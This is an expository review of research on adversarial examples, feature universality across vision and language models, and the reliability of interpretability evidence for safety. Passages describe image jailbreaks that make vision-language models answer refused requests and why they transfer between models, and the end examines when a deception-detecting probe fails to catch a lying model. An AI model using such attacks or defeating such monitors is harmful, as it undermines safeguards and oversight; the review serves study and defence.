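The version with shifted labels is more striking because a network that learned from the visible content would call every cat a deer. A network that labels cats correctly must have learned the faint pattern that the researchers added to the birds labelled "cat", and that pattern must also occur in real photographs of cats.

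### Why one change can fool several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even those with a different architecture and trained on different samples of the data. Researchers call this transfer. Transfer would be surprising if each network's errors were accidents of its own training. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data, because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features, and a change that reverses such a feature affects them all.

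"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn similar features. It tested this with five architectures. Each was trained on pictures that had been altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled to match its mistakes. A separate test measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of each type. The architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool. Five is a small number for a correlation, but the result is what the theory predicts.

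The theory also implies that if a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, a faithful heat map or other explanation has to include those patterns and will make little sense to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that forcing explanations to look sensible may hide what the network uses.

### The 2019 discussion

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the experiment that used relabelled pictures. None of the attempted replications failed, and the disagreement was about what the results meant.

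Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes had added faint traces of robust features. A change towards "cat" might make an ear slightly more pointed. When the labels are random, even a faint trace can be enough to learn from, because no other visible feature predicts the label. After training on the random-label version, a simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal pictures. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the simplified ImageNet, and the right comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The same classifier reached only 6.8% after training on the shifted labels, worse than guessing. Robust features therefore account for part of the random-label result, but the shifted-label result stands.

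The formal definition also has a gap. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) mixed a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The definition counts the mixture as useful and non-robust, although neither part is both. The experiment is stricter than the definition, because if networks relied on such mixtures, the small changes would reverse only the useless part, and training on shifted labels would teach the network nothing correct.

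*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unchanged. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, each labelled with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7%. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those labels recognised 91% of real digits. The labels contain information about the classifier that produced them. For example, if the classifier calls a horse on grass a frog, the new network can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often right.

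Wallace concludes that the experiment with relabelled pictures is another case of copying what one network has learned into another by training the second on the first's mistakes. But Ilyas and colleagues chose their wrong labels without using a network, so the information can only have come from the changes to the pictures. They replied to Wallace that a new network can copy something useful only if the original had learned something useful. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how much of what the original network learned is a property of the data and how much depends on the network.

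*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the most direct counterexamples. Its adversarial examples fooled their target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a new network of the same type only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. After a new network was trained on them with shifted labels, it classified only 2.5% of normal pictures correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content rather than the perturbations.

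Even the ordinary adversarial examples gave mixed results in this replication. In one setting, the new network gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%. In another, which limited the change in a different way, it gave the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. A network does learn something from the faint patterns, but they don't always outweigh what people can see.

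Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features, in which a network had to tell black squares from white ones. Each square had a little pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness still works after large changes to the pixels, but a ResNet-18 trained until it memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after an adversarial change of 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Stopping training early gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

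Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that some adversarial examples are bugs. They say they never meant to claim that all of them come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They claim only that some come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a network will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network anything useful, which supports the link between these two properties. Their claim is much weaker than the original paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it.

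### The same features under other kinds of training

All the networks in these experiments learned to predict labels, and a pattern that helps with this may be useless for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is true of non-robust features. They rebuilt the robust dataset and its non-robust counterpart, then trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which gives similar vectors to distorted copies of the same picture; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling, which learns to remove noise.

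After each kind of training, Li and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal vectors and tested it on normal pictures. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches when it trains on the original pictures:

relative usefulness = accuracy from the altered dataset / accuracy from the original dataset

For each dataset, Li and colleagues reported the lowest relative usefulness across the training methods. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features kept a relative usefulness of 0.65 with label training but no more than about 0.14 with contrastive learning or diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

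The non-robust dataset came from a network trained on labels, so it may have contained only the features that such networks use. Li and colleagues therefore also extracted non-robust features from networks trained in the other ways. The features from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy with contrastive learning, but only 19% with label training and 10 to 14% with the other two kinds of training. Each kind of training therefore seems to have its own non-robust features.

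The comparison is still somewhat biased against non-robust features. The visible content of the non-robust dataset comes from randomly chosen pictures and is unrelated to the labels. Training on labels makes a network learn the faint pattern that does predict them. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern when the same picture contains a large, clear object. A low score may therefore mean that the network did not learn the pattern, rather than that the pattern carries no information.

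How well adversarial examples transferred between networks depended more on the training objective than on the architecture. They transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, all trained on labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different kinds of training. Transfer between kinds of training was not uniformly poor, since some versions of the perturbations made for a contrastive network harmed a label-trained network much more than other versions did.

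Li and colleagues also questioned the robust dataset, which was filtered through a robust network but does not reliably produce another robust network. When they trained with labels and used a stronger standard evaluation, accuracy under the larger changes was 18.9%, close to the 21.9% from 2019. Without random flips and crops during training, it fell to 8.2%. Under a different limit on the changes, the robust features gave almost no protection, with accuracy of 3.5% after label training and 0.2% after contrastive learning.

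These results narrow the original explanation. The patterns exist in the data, since they help classify new photographs, but whether a network relies on them depends on how it learns. Engstrom and colleagues allowed for this in 2019, when they wrote that some useful features might be learnable only by certain architectures. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the training objective has a larger effect than the architecture does.

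### More features than dimensions

A rival account starts from superposition, the idea behind sparse autoencoders. If a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, the directions of the features can't all be at right angles. Suppose feature i has direction v_i, of length 1, and activity a_i, and the internal vector is h = Σ a_i v_i. Reading off feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_j · v_i)

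The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 features each overlap with "deer" by 0.1. A change to the picture that raises each of them by only 0.05 raises the reading for "deer" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. None of the 100 features needs to be related to deer, which would explain why the changes look like noise to people.

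*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In very small networks, vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, but the paper left open how far this explained adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to use more superposition, which made them more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

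Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect evidence from ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last block of layers, adversarial examples also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder units as normal pictures did, but a weaker type of adversarial example barely raised the number.

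Adversarial training may instead improve reconstruction by making a network discard fine detail, a fairly simple explanation that Gorton and Lewis did not think of. The network's activity would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however its features are arranged. Reconstruction is also a weak guide to features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied the final layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction, so it did not need autoencoders. In an artificial task, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples for networks with as many dimensions as classes. When networks had fewer dimensions than classes, the input changes that fooled them closely matched those predicted from the angles between their class directions.

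The same experiments suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with the same angles between their features have the same weaknesses, even if one network's feature directions are rotated relative to the other's. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and adversarial examples transferred 5% of the time. When correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, they transferred 98% of the time. So the data matter in this account too, because they shape how a network packs its features.

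The evidence from realistic models is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the vector just before the final layer. They correlated the predicted effect of an adversarial change on each class with its actual effect, leaving out the true class and the target. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without narrowing, the correlation was 0.14 in the least restricted network and rose to 0.79 when strong regularization reduced the vectors to about eight effective dimensions. Interference in the final layer therefore explains little about the more accurate networks, though interference in earlier layers might still matter.

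Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their account is compatible with much of the older one from Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on relabelled pictures works because the small changes activate combinations of features that really are useful. The two accounts differ mainly on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the feature's relation to the pixels, whereas Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. This might explain why adversarial examples transfer poorly between kinds of training, but neither of the two studies from 2025 tested it.

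### Small changes and current multimodal models

Small changes to a picture still mislead VLMs. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Its performance at describing pictures and answering questions fell to near zero after changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. LLaVA-1.5 is small and dates from 2023, but *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work in which imperceptible noise also caused errors in closed commercial models.

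The weakness seems to lie mainly in the image encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to the pictures before the model received them, performance recovered to about the level of specially hardened models. The attacker who altered the pictures had full access to the model but did not know about these transformations, so the defence may be much weaker against one who expects them. The editors of the Distill discussion warned that research on adversarial examples is prone to this kind of overestimate because the same people have to act as both attacker and defender.

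Whether an adversarial change works on several models depends on the models and on the attack's goal. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made for a CLIP model with a ViT encoder succeeded about 84% of the time on a CLIP model with a ResNet encoder, and 32 to 50% of the time on ALBEF, an image-text model from another family. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that shared training matters more than shared architecture. But all of these target models are from 2021, and the task was matching pictures with captions.

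Image jailbreaks, which are pictures altered so that a VLM answers requests it would normally refuse, have transferred much less. Two research teams reported in 2024 that they could not get them to work on VLMs other than those they were made for. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal vectors. Take two networks that compute exactly the same function, but with internal vectors that are randomly rotated relative to each other. A change to the input harms both equally. If someone adds the most harmful change to the internal vector of one network and then copies it to the other, it has only a fraction R of the effect there. R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is

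E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

where H is the length of the vector. With 4,096 entries, this is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference with ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random start. Changes to the pictures transferred between the models, but changes to the internal vectors mostly did not. They suggest that a picture acts on a VLM's language model like an internal change, because it reaches the language model as vectors rather than words. In their experiments, image jailbreaks did transfer between VLMs that converted pictures into vectors with a similar geometry. The analogy is imperfect, since a picture is an ordinary input to the VLM as a whole. But it suggests that the failed transfers of 2024 aren't a lasting protection, because developers who reuse the same encoders and training data may bring their models' vectors closer together.

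Adversarial training has helped, at least when it starts with the encoder. Earlier defences made a CLIP encoder more robust but kept its vectors close to the originals, so that developers could swap it into an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues instead took large encoders that had been adversarially trained on pictures and captions from the web, and trained the rest of the VLM around them. Under strong attack, these VLMs answered questions about pictures with accuracy 11.7 points higher on average than with the earlier defences. Adversarially training the complete VLM added another 4.3 points, but doing the same to a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder made it worse on both altered and unaltered pictures.

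They attribute the improvement to captions as well as scale. Their comparison of encoders gives only limited evidence for separating the two, because the robust encoders trained only on ImageNet were also smaller. The result also doesn't show that scale helps without adversarial training. Larger VLMs resist misleading words written in a picture better than small ones, but people can see those words, and resisting them may require a different ability from resisting changes people can't see.

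Making a model more robust may also weaken it in other ways, depending on the task. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) finds that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's encoder less expressive, and advises against relying on such fine-tuning alone. But *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarial training made CLIP encoders better at judging which pictures look alike to people, including on unaltered pictures. A convolutional encoder matched or beat ViTs of similar size on unaltered pictures, so replacing convolution with attention has not removed the problem.

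### Phenomenon, test and explanation

Small changes to an image mislead CLIP and the VLMs built on it, as they misled the classifiers of the 2010s. The earlier finding that adversarial examples transfer between models holds only in part. They transfer well between CLIP models and less well between model families, and image jailbreaks mostly do not transfer.

The test with relabelled pictures is sound for the purpose it served in 2019. Independent researchers reproduced it, and the version with shifted labels withstood the objection about leaking robust features. But its result depends on the kind of training, so success with a label-trained classifier doesn't show what a foundation model has learned. Li and colleagues tested contrastive learning on pictures alone, whereas CLIP learns from pictures with captions. An equivalent test for CLIP would be to train a new model on slightly altered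 pictures paired with the wrong captions, then check whether it matches normal pictures with the right ones.

Some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help a classifier on new pictures, but this doesn't explain in general why models are vulnerable. Overfitting can produce adversarial examples without such patterns, and superposition can produce them in small networks. A developer who blamed the data alone would try to filter out the fragile patterns, but filtering gave little protection when Li and colleagues changed the training method or the limit on changes to the pictures. The improvement in VLMs came from adversarial training of the encoder.

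## Whether different networks learn the same features

Adversarial examples may transfer partly because separate networks have learned some of the same features. Universality is the broader claim that different networks regularly learn the same features and connect them in the same ways. If it is true, researchers who work out how one model detects a dog's head also learn something about the next model; otherwise, they have to start again with every release.

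Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In* and called all three speculative. The first is that features are a network's basic units and that people can understand them. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network whose computation people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues compared these with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

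### Curve detectors

The main example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google CNN also known as GoogLeNet. An early layer contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern what makes a neuron respond:

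- An image computed to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible shows curves. This technique is called feature visualization.
- The ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation.
- Drawn curves activate it only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
- As a photograph rotates, the neuron's response fades and the response of the next neuron in the family grows.

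The other three come from the weights. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early, simpler curve detector to a later one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the next layers, units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand, following the same pattern, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later rebuilt the whole algorithm as an artificial network.

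This is strong evidence about one network, though it doesn't rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons, and many of the smaller weights remain unexplained. There was much less evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well. They also found that low-level features formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. High-low frequency detectors respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and may help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen in a single layer of InceptionV1. They are the more interesting match because the researchers hadn't expected such a feature in any network.

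Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They had no score for how similar two detectors were and no baseline to compare it with. All the networks were CNNs, and both features were simple and came from early layers. They also explained that correlated activity wouldn't be enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterise a feature in several networks, then show that similar weights connect it to other features in each network.

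### What feature visualization can miss

Everything in a feature visualization is there because it made the neuron respond more. Olah and colleagues gave the method a special role because it establishes this causal link. But a picture can activate a neuron strongly and still be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to photographs. In 2021 Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two photographs would activate a part of InceptionV1 more. People were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92% of the time after seeing strongly activating photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

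In 2023, Geirhos, who had led the 2018 texture study, worked with other colleagues to alter networks so that the visualizations showed arbitrary patterns while the networks still treated ordinary photographs as before. They also found that unaltered networks process visualizations quite differently from photographs. These findings weaken claims about features for which a visualization is the main evidence. The case for curve detectors still stands because it has six other arguments behind it.

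Single units aren't easier to understand in larger and newer vision models, either. Also in 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a similar prediction task on nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 answers. Units were no more interpretable in larger models or in models trained on more data, and no model did better than GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet, the network on which Olah and colleagues developed their methods, was therefore a favourable case.

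Comparing features across networks is difficult partly because the neuron may be the wrong unit to compare. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Sparse autoencoders can partly separate such mixtures. A researcher who applied them to InceptionV1 found curve detectors for orientations that had seemed to be missing because no single neuron represented them.

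### Comparing layers of a ResNet and a ViT

Measures that compare whole layers avoid the problem of matching neurons. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used one called centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts by showing the same m pictures to both networks. For each layer, it calculates how similar the layer's responses to every pair of pictures are, which gives an m by m table, K for one layer and L for the other. After centring both tables, it compares them:

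CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC is the sum of the products of matching entries in two centred tables, divided by (m − 1)². A CKA of 1 means both layers arrange the pictures the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Because CKA ignores rotation, two layers can get a perfect similarity score even when a description of a neuron in one fits no neuron in the other. Suppose one layer has a neuron d for dogs and a neuron c for cars, and another layer has two neurons with activities (d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2. The second layer is a rotated copy of the first, so CKA is exactly 1, but neither of its neurons detects only dogs.

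Raghu and colleagues compared ResNets and ViTs trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million pictures, so differences in training data can't explain the differences between their layers. They measured the similarity between layers using a version of HSIC that corrects for much of the similarity unrelated layers would show by chance. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the ViT's layers didn't resemble any of the ResNet's, probably because they mainly work on the class token.

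The mix of local and global heads in a ViT's first layers explains part of this. The output of the most local heads was most similar to that of the ResNet's early layers, and similarity fell steadily as the heads' range grew. So a ViT learns something like convolution but combines it with information that an early layer of a ResNet can't have.

But a ViT's lowest layers learn to attend locally only with enough data. When Raghu and colleagues trained their larger ViTs on ImageNet alone, these layers didn't learn to do so. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) found that the match between ViT and ResNet layers also changed a great deal with small datasets. In one case the ViT needed more layers than the ResNet, instead of fewer, to reach a similar representation. Whether early ViT layers resemble early ResNet layers therefore depends on how the ViT was trained, and no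 fixed rule converts a layer of one architecture into a layer of the other.

### A Spider-Man neuron in a convolutional network

Features can also differ between networks with similar architectures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in CLIP. One, which OpenAI describes as a "Spider-Man" neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings, and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a neuron recorded in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. For contrast, they show a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings of them.

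The Spider-Man neuron is in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, which is also a CNN, so a transformer's attention can't explain the difference from InceptionV1. The more likely reason is training on captions, where a photograph, a drawing and a picture of the word can all come with similar text. ImageNet has labels for spiders but none for Spider-Man. The comparison is only an illustration, since the researchers chose striking neurons and didn't search InceptionV1 for the nearest equivalent. Still, it shows that the universality Olah and colleagues observed among CNNs trained on similar photographs doesn't automatically extend to a CNN trained in another way.

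Other researchers have searched for matches systematically. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons in different vision models that respond to the same parts of the same pictures, and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match. They found a set of these "Rosetta Neurons" across several architectures, training tasks and datasets. In 2025 Thasarathan and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once, so that the models shared a single dictionary. Many of its units stood for recognisable concepts in every model.

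Both results support universality for some features, but neither method shows how much of a network is universal. A search for matches returns only the matches, and training a shared dictionary favors features the models have in common. Both methods also need a comparison with untrained networks, because Heap and colleagues found readable units in untrained language models, and two untrained vision models that preserve the edges in a picture might well have matching neurons.

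### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for a more ambitious kind of universality in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which networks' representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know real things only by their shadows.

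To measure convergence, they give two models the same n items and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, the score is

s = (1/nk) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

For a vision model and a language model, each item is a picture with its caption. Suppose one item is a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption. The vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, and the language model finds the ten most similar captions. If three items are in both sets, the lighthouse scores 0.3.

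Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were also more similar to each other. On 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia, better language models were more similar to vision models. Even so, a language model and a vision model shared at most 16% of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 1%, so the similarity is real, but the paper leaves open whether it reflects strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences.

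They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world made of separate events, where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain models that learn which observations occur close together will then end up with vectors that satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on descriptions would arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues use themselves. Consistent with this, they found that longer captions raised the score.

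### Shuffled captions and larger collections

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out two ways such scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations have not converged. Larger models have longer vectors, and with a fixed number of pictures, longer vectors get a higher CKA even if they are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so a deeper model has more chances of a lucky match.

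Their baseline is the score for shuffled data. They pair every picture with a random caption, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. If τ is the level that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

With τ at 0.3, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.4 to 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

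A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero. The correction also barely weakens the original argument, which relied on neighbour overlap rather than CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a "very weak trend" for CKA.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) criticised neighbour overlap as a measure in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 items, a photograph of a red sports car may have no close neighbours, so two models may agree on the least bad options. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. At one million items, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely. The score held steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, which means the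 models agree on broad groups.

The paper's most useful baseline is a pair of models that handle the same kind of data. In the same large collections, two language models of different sizes, or the vision models DINOv2 and CLIP, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop to 0.008. This is encouraging for applying findings from one vision model to another, although two large models from the 2020s may agree with each other more than either does with a CNN from 2015.

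Koepke and colleagues also compared how models order all pairs of ImageNet pictures by similarity. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51 to 58% of that between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues attribute the gap to fine detail within categories, but the figure was higher within single categories, at 77 to 85%, which fits that explanation poorly. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) had concluded, more favourably, that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that people also make.

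Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show how much these conclusions depend on the measure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work mixed up two questions: whether models agree locally or globally, and whether they agree on which items are related or on the distances between them. To measure global agreement without comparing distances, they linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after correction with shuffled data. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the similarity weakened and the trend flattened.

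Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this global measure largely reflects local structure. The shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the models shared. They also found that the effect of correcting with the shuffled baseline can depend on how layers are chosen. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers turned a positive trend of CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), but at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

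Shuffling also can't show whether training produced the similarity. It tests whether two models respond alike to the same item, and two untrained models may do that because they receive the same input. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so a score of 0.612 isn't evidence of shared learning on its own. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. That doesn't follow from these two numbers, since training could have replaced the similarity that came from the architecture with a smaller amount of learned similarity.

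Even a perfect score on any of these measures wouldn't show that two models work the same way. Both can place the same photographs of boats close together, one because it detects hulls and the other because it detects water. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that a vector's correlation with something in the world doesn't settle what it represents, and that finding out requires examining how the rest of the system uses the vector.

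### The same job in a different place

Trott distinguishes five senses in which circuits can be "the same", which help specify what might carry over between networks: function, position, development during training, relation to other parts, and geometry. The seven arguments about curve detectors establish the detectors' function and their relation to other parts of InceptionV1. The matching detectors in AlexNet and VGG19 are evidence that the function is shared, but showing that the relation is shared would require comparing the networks' weights.

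Trott's experiment on heads that attend to the previous token tested development and position. If A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens, its score is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Trott measured the average share of a head's attention that goes to the previous token. The measurements used ten English stories and covered 16 points in the training of models with 14 to 410 million parameters.

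The heads emerged at a similar point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, so a single curve fitted to the strongest head of every model explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the head developed slightly earlier and ended up attending more strongly to the previous token. But in the smallest models, it formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, despite identical architecture and data. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect it to match between runs.

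The agreement in timing is a little less impressive than it looks. Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the training curves of models of the same size and 0.95 between those of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what the model uses them for, so even the agreement in function is provisional.

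There is better evidence that different networks learn induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. As Trott notes, researchers have found them in language models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and they work together with a head that attends to the previous token. Any model that predicts text would benefit from what they do, which is a good reason to expect them in a model nobody has examined yet. There is a similar reason to expect curve detectors in vision models, but a much weaker one to expect the Spider-Man neuron, because it depends on what the training captions happened to mention.

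A claim about what a part of a network does can therefore remain true in a new model even when a claim about which neuron, layer or head does it becomes false. In nearly all of Trott's training runs, the language model learned a head that attends to the previous token, but in some runs that head wasn't in layer 3, even though only the random start had changed. Someone who applies a functional claim to a new model still has to find the part again and test what it does there. If the search fails, the function may still be present in a form the search didn't cover. InceptionV1, for example, seemed to lack certain orientations until someone looked for directions instead of neurons.

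## How long interpretability evidence about safety stays valid

Safety arguments that rely on interpretability findings also need new tests when the model changes. Suppose a company releases an assistant with the statement "an internal detector shows that this model does not deceive". The detector is a probe that raises an alarm if the model's internal activity resembles the activity recorded during known lies. It raised no alarms in the company's 10,000 test conversations.

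The statement depends on four premises, and different events can void each of them.

| Premise | What would void it |
|---|---|
| The detector measures deception | A similar detector works as well on a network with random weights, or a better tool gives a different reading |
| The tested model is the one people use | The company fine-tunes or replaces the model |
| The mechanism works the same way on new inputs | People use the model in a setting the tests left out |
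| The finding bears on the risk | Researchers reinterpret what the detector responds to, or the harm doesn't require deception |

Some arithmetic shows how the evidence can weaken. Let p be the share of conversations in which the model deceives, s the share of those in which the detector raises an alarm, and n the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent and there are no false alarms, the probability of getting no alarms at all is (1 − ps)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/(ns), so the company can say with 95% confidence that

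p ≤ 3/(ns)

If a detector that catches 90% of deception raises no alarms in 10,000 conversations, the model deceives in at most about one conversation in 3,000. If the detector catches only 10%, the limit rises to one in 333, and if it catches nothing, the lack of alarms provides no evidence about deception. The test results are the same in all three cases. How long they remain good evidence depends largely on whether the detector continues to catch a high share of deception.

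### What the detector measures

Probes and sparse autoencoders can score well even on networks with random weights, so the company first has to compare its detector with one trained on a random-weight network. Beating that baseline once isn't enough, because a better tool can change how earlier results are interpreted, as the Jacobian lens did for results from the logit lens.

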